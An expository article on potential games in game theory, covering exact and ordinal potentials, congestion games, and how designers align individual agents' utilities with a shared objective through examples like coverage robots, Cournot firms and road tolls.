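# Potential games: making individual agents' utilities follow a shared objective

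## Private payoffs and a shared objective: the problem and the basic terms

In game theory, a game is any situation where one party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, tracks what each player gains or loses when that player alone changes its choice. The concept comes from a 1996 paper by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Engineers have since applied it to the problem of getting many separate decision makers, such as robots, sensors or radios, to serve a common objective when each acts only on its own payoff.

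### Two robots and two sites

A game has a set of agents, also called players, and each agent has a set of actions to choose from. A joint action lists one action for every agent. Suppose two robots must each choose one of two sites to watch. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and a site's value counts only once even if both robots watch it. Each robot has two actions, so there are four joint actions.

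The global objective, W, is the function of all the agents' actions that the system's designer wants to be high. When W is a total value to be shared out, the literature usually calls it welfare. For the robots, W is the total value of the sites that at least one robot covers: 14 when they separate, 10 when both take A, and 4 when both take B. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) lists staff scheduling, facility siting and file caching in wireless networks among larger problems of the same form.

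A utility is the quantity a single agent tries to maximise, and it need not resemble W. Suppose that robots at the same site split its value equally. A robot alone at A then collects 10, and two robots there collect 5 each. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) write the general rule as a sum over the resources an agent selects, where each term is the value the resource produces with its present number of users, divided by that number.

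| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | W | Robot 1's utility | Robot 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A | B | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| B | A | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| B | B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A unilateral change is a change of action by one agent while all the others keep theirs. An agent's best response is an action that gives it the highest utility, given what the others are doing. A joint action is a pure Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent can gain by a unilateral change, which means that every agent is playing a best response. In symbols, a joint action a is an equilibrium if Uᵢ(a) ≥ Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action a′ᵢ, where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. "Pure" means that agents do not randomise their actions.

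W is highest, at 14, when the robots are apart. But the robot at B then has a utility of 4 and would get 5 at A, so it moves. Once both are at A, neither gains by leaving, because a robot alone at B gets only 4. If both start at B, either can raise its utility from 2 to 10 by moving to A. A is therefore each robot's best response whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium has both robots at A, where W is 10.

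The move from B to A raised the mover's utility by 1 and lowered W by 4. The 5 that the mover now collects at A comes entirely from the other robot's share, because a second visitor adds no value there, and B is left unwatched. Marden and Wierman's *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* describes the general problem with equal sharing as players' utilities being out of line with what each contributes to the global welfare.

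Equal sharing works in some cases. If B were worth 6, the robot there would stay, because half of A is only 5, and the robots would settle on the best joint action. But Singh and Brown point out that the designer may not know the exact resources or the agents' exact options when choosing the rule. The designer therefore needs a rule for the utilities that leads agents who pursue them to choose joint actions with high W in all the cases that may arise.

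### Local information in place of central commands

With two robots and two sites, a central computer could send one robot to each, and no game would be needed. Central control is harder in bigger systems. Paccagnan argues that the agents' spatial spread, privacy and number, along with the quantity of information, rule out central decision making. Singh and Brown add that communication links can fail and that an adversary can jam them. Marden and Wierman expect a distributed system to keep working when individual agents fail, and to need less communication.

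Even a central computer might not find the best joint action. Paccagnan's general version of the coverage problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. A central planner would also have to settle for an approximation, so it is often fairer to compare a group of self-directed agents with a good approximation than with the true optimum.

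In that case, a designer wants agents that do well on local information. In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, Li and Marden (2013) define "local" using an agent's neighbour set, which contains the agents whose choices affect its objective function. One objective function is more local than another if its neighbour set is strictly smaller.

This requirement counts against the most obvious fix for the robots, which is to give each of n agents the utility W/n, an equal share of the objective. Each robot would then get 7 when they separate and 5 when both are at A, so neither would choose to join the other at A. Marden and Wierman confirm that any joint action that maximises W is an equilibrium under this rule, but they call the rule typically impractical because each player has to know the structure of W and every other player's choice to work out its own utility. The equal split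 of each site requires much less information, because a robot only has to count the robots at its own site.

An agent may not even know that count. In Singh and Brown's model, each agent has a list of the agents it can observe, and its utility depends only on those. A robot that cannot see its partner values A at the full 10 and goes there wherever its partner goes. If neither robot can see the other, both pick A. This is the same bad result as under the equal split, except that here neither robot expects to share.

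### Programmed agents and agents with their own preferences

So far we have assumed that a designer can choose the robots' utilities. This is possible for machines and software, but not for people. Gopalakrishnan (2010), in *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control*, notes that economic systems inherit their decision makers, while engineers design theirs. Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, similarly distinguish between using game theory to describe and influence behaviour in societies and using it to prescribe behaviour in engineered systems.

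When agents are engineered, "self-interested" is little more than a figure of speech. Drones on a rescue mission have no interests of their own, and a drone's utility is a number that a programmer chose for its software to maximise. Paccagnan calls such agents programmable machines and explicitly uses game theory to derive algorithms, not to describe self-interested agents. Marden and Wierman treat the two cases together. Their planner may lack the authority to assign players to resources, as in a transport system, or may have that authority and prefer not to use it, as when an engineer builds sensors as autonomous agents.

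Drivers for a ride-hailing company, by contrast, wait where they expect to earn most, while the company may want some minimum coverage of the whole city. Paccagnan argues that a good decision rule is not enough in such systems, since the drivers also need a reason to follow it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes this situation in the notation of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for agents with their own interests. In its formula, an agent's payoff is its valuation of the outcome, which depends on the agent's private information, plus a transfer. The designer chooses how the agents' information determines the outcome, and what transfers go with it. The designer cannot change the valuations or choose transfers that add up to a net payment to the agents.

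A transfer can change people's behaviour by changing the cost of an action, without changing what they want. New York's congestion charge is an example. Since January 2025, drivers have paid $9 to take a passenger car into Manhattan's central business district during the day and evening. In the first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11 percent, according to the MTA, the city's transit authority. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities, and found that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11 percent. Speeds also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers bound for the zone often use.

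Cook and colleagues also note that existing schemes fall far short of the theoretical ideal, in which each driver would pay for the delay they impose on others. Real schemes price some roads at some hours, often at a flat rate. The designer of a robot's software has much more freedom, and can in principle assign a different number to every joint action. The mathematics of potential games applies in both settings, but a utility that an engineer can easily write may be impossible to reproduce for human drivers with any toll or payment.

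### Utilities first, then a learning rule

Li and Marden divide the engineer's work into two steps. The engineer first sets up the game by defining each agent's available choices and local objective function. The engineer then specifies a distributed learning algorithm, a rule each agent uses to revise its action based on what it observes, so that the group reaches an equilibrium or some other desirable operating point.

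One simple learning rule has the agents take turns, each switching to its best response. Suppose the two robots start together at B under the equal split. The first moves to A, raising its payoff from 2 to 10. The second would now get 4 at B and 5 at A, so it follows, and then neither moves again. The rule reached the only equilibrium in two moves, and a cleverer rule would have ended there too. The missing 4 units of W are entirely the result of the equal split.

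The two steps cannot always be handled separately. Gopalakrishnan observes that a learning rule can work well with one choice of utilities and badly with another, and that in most applications up to 2010 designers had therefore chosen the two together, separately for each use. Sometimes there is no equilibrium for any learning rule to reach. Marden and Wierman give a small example of this with equal sharing, in which the value of a resource depends on who is using it. At the first resource, player 1 alone produces 6, player 2 alone produces 4, and the two together produce 6. At the second resource, the figures are 5, 1 and 10.

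Both players start at the first resource, where they earn 3 each. Player 1 moves to the second resource and earns 5. Player 2, now earning 4 alone at the first, follows because they earn 5 each when both are at the second. Player 1 then returns to the first resource, where it earns 6 alone. This leaves player 2 with 1, so it also returns to the first resource and earns 3, which restores the starting position. Each move raises the payoff of the player who makes it, and the cycle can repeat forever.

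A potential function rules out such circles. Whenever an agent raises its own utility by a unilateral change, the potential rises too, so agents who improve one at a time can never return to an earlier joint action. If there are finitely many joint actions, the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If the designer can make the shared objective W the potential, each of these changes also raises W.

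Gopalakrishnan builds an architecture on this and compares it to the internet, where many kinds of applications and physical networks connect through a single standard, the Internet Protocol. Potential games play the role of that standard. Utilities and learning rules can be designed separately, as long as the utilities produce a potential game and the learning rules work on potential games. An engineer can then combine an existing utility design with an existing learning rule. Li and Marden add that potential games are robust to delays and differences in timing, since agents can reach an equilibrium even if their clocks run at different rates and their information arrives late. They criticize the methods then available for choosing utilities, which produced potential games but typically did not guarantee that the utilities would be local or the equilibria efficient.

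## What a potential function is and which games have one

Monderer and Shapley defined several kinds of potential function, which differ in how closely the potential must follow the agents' utilities. Each definition directly constrains only what happens when one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs fixed.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

The strictest kind is the exact potential. A function P of the joint action is an exact potential if, for every agent i, every two of its actions aᵢ and a′ᵢ, and all choices a₋ᵢ by the others,

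Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Under the equal split, the two robots' game has an exact potential P. P is 15 when both are at A, 14 when they are apart, and 6 when both are at B. A robot that moves from B to join the other at A gains 1, and P rises from 14 to 15. A robot that moves from B to A while the other stays at B gains 8, and P rises from 6 to 14. One function works for both robots even though their utilities differ when they are apart, because P only has to match the changes in a robot's utility when it moves and need not equal either robot's utility.

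Suppose that an engineer now records robot 2's utility in units half as large, so that all its numbers double. Robot 2 makes the same choices as before, but the exact potential is gone. Start with both robots at B. If robot 1 moves to A first and robot 2 follows, their gains are 8 and 2, so P would have to rise by 10. If robot 2 moves first, the gains are 16 and 1, so P would have to rise by 17 between the same two joint actions. A weighted potential allows for differences of scale like this one. It gives each agent a positive weight wᵢ and requires that

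Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = wᵢ · [P(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

With weights of 1 for robot 1 and 2 for robot 2, the old potential works again.

An ordinal potential only has to move in the same direction as the utility of the agent that makes the change:

Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) if and only if P(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Monderer and Shapley's example is Cournot competition, the standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price F(Q) depends on their total output Q. If each unit costs every firm the same amount c, firm i earns qᵢ(F(Q) − c) from an output of qᵢ. The function P = q₁q₂⋯qₙ(F(Q) − c) is firm i's profit multiplied by the product of its rivals' outputs. Firm i cannot change that product, which is positive as long as every firm produces something, so a change in firm i's output raises P exactly when it raises firm i's profit.

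A generalised ordinal potential P must rise whenever an agent gains from its own change, but it may rise or fall when the agent's utility stays the same, whereas an ordinal potential must stay constant in that case. Every exact potential is also a weighted potential, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is a generalised ordinal one.

### Equilibria and the finite improvement property

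In a game with finitely many joint actions, P reaches its maximum at one or more of them. If an agent could gain by changing only its own action from there, that change would raise P above its maximum, which is impossible. Any joint action that maximizes P is therefore a pure equilibrium. This argument works for all four kinds of potential.

A game can also have equilibria where P is below its maximum. Suppose two people want to meet, and each gets 2 if they both go to the park, 1 if they both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Their shared payoff is an exact potential, and its maximum is at the park. Meeting at the station is also an equilibrium, because a person who switches to the park alone gets 0 instead of 1. With an exact, weighted or ordinal potential, a joint action is an equilibrium if and only if no agent can raise P by changing only its own action.

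An improvement path is a sequence of unilateral changes in which each change benefits the agent that makes it. Since P rises at every step, every such path in a finite game ends at an equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley call this the finite improvement property. It holds whichever agent moves next, and whether that agent picks its best response or any other improvement, but the agents must move one at a time. If the two people start at different places and both switch at once, they miss each other again, and this can repeat forever. The property also puts no useful limit on the number of steps, which the report discusses with learning rules.

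*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) restates the theorem that a game with the finite improvement property always has a generalised ordinal potential. In a finite game, one such potential P assigns to each joint action the length of the longest improvement path that ends there. An improving move extends that path by one step, so P is at least one higher at the new joint action.

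However, a game can have the finite improvement property without having an ordinal potential. Monderer and Shapley show this with a game in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From Top-Left, player 1 gains by switching to Bottom. Player 2 then gains by switching to Right, and player 1 gains by switching back to Top. Neither player can gain by switching from Top-Right, so every improvement path ends there after at most three steps. An ordinal potential would have to rise at each of these steps, which would make it higher at Top-Right than at Top-Left. But it would also have to be equal at both, because player 2 gets 0 at each, so no ordinal potential exists. A generalised ordinal potential can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the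 path.

### The four-step test

An exact potential is unique up to an additive constant. If P and P′ are both exact potentials of a game, any change in one agent's action changes both by the same amount, so P − P′ stays fixed. Changing the agents' actions one at a time can turn any joint action into any other, so P − P′ is the same for every joint action.

This also gives a way to build the potential. We can assign any value to a starting joint action, then reach each of the others through unilateral changes, adding the change in the moving agent's utility at each step. This fails only if two paths to the same joint action give different totals, as they did when robot 2's utility was doubled.

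Monderer and Shapley proved that checking four-step cycles is enough to tell whether a game has an exact potential. In each cycle, two agents switch actions one after the other, then switch back in the same order, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The game has an exact potential if and only if the moving agents' gains sum to zero around every such cycle.

For the robots, start with both at A:

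| Step | Mover's utility | Gain | P after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 moves to B | 5 to 4 | −1 | 14 |
| Robot 1 moves to B | 10 to 2 | −8 | 6 |
| Robot 2 returns to A | 2 to 10 | +8 | 14 |
| Robot 1 returns to A | 4 to 5 | +1 | 15 |

The gains sum to 0, and this game has only one square, so an exact potential exists. A starting value of 15 produces the numbers in the last column, but any other starting value would also work.

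Matching pennies has no potential function. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both show heads, player 2 can switch to tails and go from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails, player 2 gains 2 by returning to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. This brings them back to two heads, but the gains sum to 8 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. Since every step was an improvement for the player who moved, it has no generalised ordinal potential either. The cycle covers all four outcomes, so there is also no pure equilibrium.

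*Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) states the same test in terms of order, requiring that two players' gains have the same total whichever of them moves first. This makes it easier to see why checking small squares is enough. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring moves by different players turns one route into another with the same endpoints. If no swap changes the total gain, all these routes have the same total.

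Few games have an exact potential. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a formula for how many independent equations a game's payoffs must satisfy to have one. A game with two agents and two actions each has eight payoffs, which must satisfy one equation. With ten agents and two actions each, there are 10,240 payoffs and 4,097 equations. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely violate a single equation, so an exact potential normally comes from some structure in the game.

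The test also requires many checks in large games. Two agents with ten actions each have 2,025 squares. Sandholm reports an unpublished result by Hino that cuts this to 81. If each agent's actions are numbered in any order, only squares made of neighbouring actions need checking, because larger squares are made up of these and the steps along the inner edges cancel. But the number of squares still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have nearly 50 million squares, so engineers usually prove that a potential exists from the form of the utilities.

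### Games with continuous actions

Some agents choose from a continuous range, such as a radio's transmission power or a firm's output. If the utilities are smooth, an exact potential has the same slope as each agent's utility in the direction of that agent's own action: ∂Uᵢ/∂aᵢ = ∂P/∂aᵢ. Differentiating this with respect to another agent's action aⱼ gives the mixed derivative ∂²P/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ on the right. Starting with agent j and then differentiating with respect to aᵢ gives the same mixed derivative, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Every pair of agents must therefore satisfy

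∂²Uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ = ∂²Uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ.

In other words, a small increase in j's action must change i's marginal gain by as much as a small increase in i's action changes j's. This is the four-step test applied to a very small square. Monderer and Shapley showed that the condition is also sufficient when each agent chooses a number from an interval. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) extends this result to actions with several dimensions, such as a position in space. The condition must then hold between each coordinate of one agent's action and each coordinate of the other's, and the set of joint actions must be convex.

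Adding up gains along a route becomes an integral:

P(a) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂Uᵢ/∂aᵢ)(x(t)) · xᵢ′(t) dt,

where x(t) is any piecewise smooth path from a fixed starting point to a.

Monderer and Shapley apply this to what they call quasi-Cournot competition. The price falls linearly with total output, F(Q) = α − βQ, and can become negative, while each firm can have its own smooth cost function. The mixed derivative of firm i's profit is −β for every pair of firms, so an exact potential exists whatever the costs are.

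Take two firms with no costs and a price of 12 − Q. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), with a slope of 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ in its own output. Start with no output and raise firm 1's first, which contributes 12q₁ − q₁² to the integral. Raising firm 2's output afterwards contributes 12q₂ − q₁q₂ − q₂². The potential is therefore

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The potential is highest when each firm produces 4, which is the equilibrium. Each firm then earns 16, but each would earn 18 if both produced 3, so the potential is not their total profit.

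Arefizadeh and colleagues also give a formula that needs no derivatives or continuity. It changes the agents' actions one after another, from a starting point to the final joint action, and adds up each agent's change in cost or utility. This is the construction used for the robots, and it also works for continuous actions. But the finite improvement property does not carry over, because agents with a continuous range of actions can make ever smaller improvements without end.

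### The common part and the part an agent cannot affect

The definition of an exact potential has a simple consequence. Subtract P from agent i's utility and call what remains Dᵢ. When agent i changes its action, Uᵢ and P change by the same amount, so Dᵢ does not change at all. It can depend only on what the others do:

Uᵢ(a) = P(a) + Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

Conversely, if all the utilities have this form with the same P, then Dᵢ cancels whenever agent i compares two of its own actions, and P is an exact potential. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes an exact potential game as the sum of a coordination game, in which all players receive the same payoff P, and a dummy game, in which each player i receives a payoff Dᵢ that its own action does not affect.

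For the robots, D₁ is −10 when robot 2 is at A and −4 when robot 2 is at B. If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at B, robot 1's utility is 14 − 4 = 10 and robot 2's utility is 14 − 10 = 4.

The part of an agent's payoff that it cannot affect has no influence on its choices, but can greatly affect how well it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so an exact potential is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both do. The rest of a player's payoff is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects. Each player's defection therefore lowers this part of the other's payoff by 5, and neither takes that loss into account. The potential is highest when both defect,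 although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

### Congestion games

Congestion games are the most important family of potential games. The economist Robert Rosenthal studied them in 1973, before the general theory existed. Each action in a congestion game is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route. A resource r gives each of its users a payoff vᵣ(k) that depends only on the number of users k. An agent's utility is the sum of the payoffs from the resources it uses. For a road, the payoff is negative and represents a delay.

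Rosenthal proved that all such games have a pure equilibrium, using the function

P(a) = Σᵣ [vᵣ(1) + vᵣ(2) + … + vᵣ(nᵣ)],

where nᵣ is the number of agents using resource r in the joint action a. It is as if the users arrived at each resource one by one and each was credited with the payoff on arrival.

To see that P is an exact potential, suppose an agent changes its set of resources. At each resource it joins, the number of users rises from k to k + 1, which adds vᵣ(k + 1) to P, and the agent now receives that same amount there. At each resource it leaves, the sum loses its last term, which is what the agent used to receive there. Resources it keeps contribute the same amount as before to both P and its utility. The change in P therefore equals the change in the agent's utility.

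The robots are playing a congestion game. Site A gives 10 to a lone robot and 5 to each of two, so P is 10 + 5 = 15 when both are at A. P is 10 + 4 = 14 when they are apart and 4 + 2 = 6 when both are at B. The four-step walk produced the same numbers.

Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. In other words, one can describe each action as a set of resources without changing any payoffs. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof, and TTIC's *Homework # 2* (2026), from an algorithmic game theory course, guides students through a two-stage construction.

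The construction follows the split into a common part and a part that the agent cannot affect. For the common part, it creates one resource for each joint action. An agent uses that resource only when it plays its part of the joint action, so all the agents use it only when the joint action occurs. The resource then gives each agent a utility of P, and otherwise it gives zero.

For the other part, there is one resource for each agent i and each combination of actions by the others. Agent i uses this resource whatever action it takes. Each other agent uses it unless that agent plays its own action from the combination. Agent i is therefore the only user exactly when the others play the combination, and the resource then gives it a utility of Dᵢ. With more than one user, the resource gives a utility of zero.

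The two-robot game requires eight of these resources, four for each part. They are used only in the calculation and do not correspond to anything at the sites. One of them gives nothing to a single user and 15 to each of two users, so sharing it raises the payoff, whereas ordinary congestion lowers it. The theorem therefore means that Rosenthal's formula covers all finite games with an exact potential, including those that are not about crowding. *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* shows that the resources can be the links of a network, with routes as the actions.

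### Players of unequal weight

Rosenthal's argument depends on the users of a resource being interchangeable. In Marden and Wierman's example of two players who cycle forever, the value of a resource depends on which player is using it. The gains around that cycle are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 6 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

Traffic has a milder form of this problem, because a truck takes up more of a road than a car does. In a weighted congestion game, each player has a demand, and the cost of a resource depends on the total demand on it. *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* shows that every finite game, with or without a potential, can be represented as a weighted network congestion game.

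Whether a potential exists then depends on the shape of the cost functions. *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) uses a model in which a player's cost for each resource it uses is its demand times the resource's cost. Suppose a truck with a demand of 2 and a car with a demand of 1 can each take a shared road or stay on a private one, and let the shared road's cost be the square of its load. If the truck enters first, its cost is 2 × 4 = 8 and the car's is then 1 × 9 = 9, for a total of 17. If the car enters first, its cost is 1 and the truck's is then 2 × 9 = 18, for a total of 19. The private roads contribute the same amount in either order. The totals differ by 2, so no exact potential exists. If the shared road's cost equals its load instead, the total is 4 + 3 = 7 in one order and 1 + 6 = 7 in the other.

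Harks and colleagues write the general condition for a cost function c as

(x − y) · c(x + y + z) − x · c(x + z) + y · c(y + z) = 0,

where x and y are the demands of the two players who move, and z is the demand of everyone else on the resource. They show that if this holds for all demands, the slope of c at any load must equal its average slope since any earlier load. Only a straight line has this property. Affine cost functions, of the form c(load) = a · load + b, are therefore the only ones that guarantee an exact potential in every weighted congestion game. (The proof assumes only that the costs do not become infinite at ordinary loads.)

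A particular game can still have an exact potential with other costs. Harks and colleagues construct such a game with three players, whose demands are 1, 2 and 5. The cost is 0 up to a load of 1, rises to 10 at a load of 3, falls to 8 at a load of 5, and returns to 10 for loads of 6 or more. This works because those demands can produce only a few different loads, and the costs at those loads happen to satisfy the condition, which could easily fail if a fourth player were added.

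For continuous costs, Harks and colleagues find that allowing a weighted potential adds only one more family, exponential functions of the form a · exp(φ · load) + b, with the same φ for every resource. They also find that when players choose how much demand to place as well as where to place it, as in Cournot competition with markets as the resources, only affine functions guarantee a weighted potential.

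A game without any of these potentials may still have a pure equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed. Harks and Klimm later showed that for any twice continuously differentiable cost functions outside the affine and exponential families, some weighted congestion game with those costs has no pure equilibrium.

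## When the potential is the shared objective, and when it is not

A finite game with a potential has at least one pure equilibrium, and agents who improve one at a time will reach one. That equilibrium need not be good for the designer's global objective W, because the definition of a potential refers only to the agents' utilities.

The prisoner's dilemma, where the potential P is highest when both players defect, shows how far apart the two can be. In Monderer and Shapley's own version, P ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse order of the players' total payoff:

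| Outcome | Payoffs | Total payoff | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Only one defects | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 9 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |

The first player to defect gains 3 and the second gains 1, so the finite improvement property guarantees only that both players end up defecting, which lowers their total payoff from 12 to 9 and then to 2.

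The disagreement is smaller with the two robots and the equal split. P and W move in opposite directions only when a robot alone at B joins the other at A, which raises P from 14 to 15 and lowers W from 14 to 10. However, that move determines where the robots end up. P includes the second visitor's payoff of 5 at A, although that visitor adds nothing to W.

The same gap explains Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey worse. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes six travellers and two highways. Each highway has one section with a delay of 10x when x travellers use it and another with a delay of 50 + x. With three travellers on each highway, everyone's delay is 83. A new link with a delay of 10 + x lets a traveller use both of the 10x sections. One traveller switches to this route and reduces their delay by 2,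 then a traveller from the other highway follows and reduces theirs by 1. After that, nobody can gain by moving, and all six have a delay of 92. This is a congestion game, so Rosenthal's formula gives a potential. Here the formula adds up delays, so the potential falls when a traveller switches to a faster route. It goes from 432 to 430 to 429, while the travellers' total delay rises from 498 to 524 to 552.

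### Aligned utilities

An agent's utility is aligned with the shared objective W if, when that agent alone changes its action, its utility rises exactly when W rises. The change in utility can equal the change in W, be a positive multiple wᵢ of it, or only have the same sign. If all the agents' utilities are aligned in one of these ways, W is an exact, weighted or ordinal potential of the game, respectively.

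Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, call a system "factored" if each agent's utility and the global objective always rank that agent's moves in the same way. They note that any utility of the form "W minus something the agent cannot affect" has this property. For exact alignment, the converse also holds, because the earlier split of a utility into the potential and a part Dᵢ that the agent cannot affect now applies with W in place of P:

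Uᵢ(a) = W(a) + Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

Proportional alignment gives wᵢW(a) + Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

If only the sign has to match, hold the others' actions fixed and compare two of agent i's actions. If they give the same W, they must give the agent the same utility, and if one gives a higher W, it must give a higher utility. The agent's own action can therefore matter only through W, and

Uᵢ(a) = fᵢ(W(a), a₋ᵢ),

where fᵢ is strictly increasing in W. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proves a theorem of this kind for systems that change over time.

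Giving each of the two robots a utility of W/2 is proportional alignment with a factor of one half and no extra term. The designer can choose Dᵢ freely, and choosing it so that utilities are based on marginal contributions means each agent needs to know much less about the others.

A designer can check for exact alignment by testing whether P − W is the same for every joint action, since an exact potential is unique up to a constant. For the robots under the equal split, P − W is 5 when both are at A, 0 when they are apart and 2 when both are at B, so their utilities are not exactly aligned with W. The move from B to join the other robot at A rules out even the weakest form of alignment.

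A local goal can look sensible without matching the shared objective. *Efficient routing of multiple vehicles with no communications* (Arsie and Frazzoli, 2018) considers vehicles that visit targets appearing at random places. The designer wants a short average wait before a vehicle reaches each target. If each vehicle instead tries to maximise the number of targets it visits, the proposed policy leads to an equilibrium, but the average wait can be longer than necessary. This is because a vehicle can increase its count by reaching a target just ahead of another vehicle, which barely shortens the wait.

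### Repairing a game with a toll

When utilities are not aligned with the shared objective, a price can sometimes align them. Suppose four drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes 4 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes x minutes when x drivers use it. The total delay is 4(4 − x) + x² minutes, which is lowest, at 12, when two drivers take each road.

The drivers do not settle with two on the narrow road, because a third can cut their own trip from 4 minutes to 3 by joining them. The fourth driver would then take 4 minutes on either road and has no reason to prefer one. The equilibria therefore have three or four drivers on the narrow road, with total delays of 13 and 16 minutes.

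Now charge each driver on the narrow road a toll worth x − 1 minutes. When there are x drivers on it, each pays x + (x − 1) = 2x − 1 in time and toll together. Rosenthal's formula adds up these costs as if the drivers arrived one by one, and 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2x − 1) = x². That is exactly the narrow road's total delay, so the potential of the game with the toll is the total delay on both roads:

| Drivers on the narrow road | Total delay | P without the toll | P with the toll |
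|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 16 |

With two drivers on the narrow road, each pays 3, and a third would pay 5 to join them. With three, each pays 5 and would rather take the wide road. Every equilibrium therefore has exactly two drivers on the narrow road.

The total delay leaves out the tolls because they are treated as only moving money from drivers to the planner, but the drivers may count them. At the new equilibrium, they bear 12 minutes of delay plus tolls worth 2 minutes, which is more than the 13 minutes they bore with three drivers on the narrow road. Refunding each driver half a minute's worth offsets the tolls, as long as the refund is a fixed amount that no driver can change by switching roads. If the planner instead divides the toll revenue equally among the four drivers, three on the narrow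 road becomes an equilibrium again, because a driver who leaves it would save 1 minute's worth of time and toll but lose the same amount in refund.

A driver on the narrow road delays each of the other x − 1 drivers by one minute, so the toll of x − 1 equals the total delay that driver imposes on the others. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing and trace it to Arthur Pigou. In its usual form, the planner works out the best outcome and charges each person the external cost they would impose there. Here that would be a flat toll of 1, under which two drivers on the narrow road is an equilibrium, but so is three.

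In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2005) instead has a planner charge people for their current effects on others, whether or not behaviour is already efficient. The model allows any finite number of people and actions. Part of a person's payoff depends on how many people choose each action, and the planner knows this part. The rest depends on the person's private preferences among actions, which the planner does not know. The price of an action is the harm that one more person choosing it does to everyone else, or a subsidy if it benefits them. Sandholm proves that, whatever the private preferences are, the game with these prices has an exact potential equal to the total payoff before prices. The planner can therefore align the game without knowing which outcome is best. Inferior equilibria can still exist. For example, if people benefit from using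 the same technology as others, they may all stay with a worse one because nobody gains by switching alone.

With a very large number of drivers, no single driver has a noticeable effect on traffic, and integrals replace the sums. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm charges each driver a toll of u·c′(u), where c(u) is the delay on a street carrying traffic u. A driver's delay and toll then add up to c(u) + u·c′(u), the slope of the street's total delay, u·c(u). The potential adds up these slopes, so it equals the total delay. Each street's toll depends only on the traffic on that street, so the planner can set it without knowing how many people want to travel. If the delay functions are not too concave, the efficient traffic pattern is the only equilibrium, and drivers reach it under many different rules for adjusting their routes.

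Sandholm also uses proportional alignment to find cheaper prices. In the example of the wide and narrow roads, now with a continuous flow of 4 units instead of four drivers, the usual toll on the narrow road would be x. A subsidy of 2 on the wide road, with no toll, works just as well. Drivers then compare a net cost of 2 on the wide road with x on the narrow one, so the flow splits evenly. The potential is exactly half the total delay, so the same split minimizes both. This works only if everyone has to travel, since a subsidy could otherwise attract people who would be better off at home.

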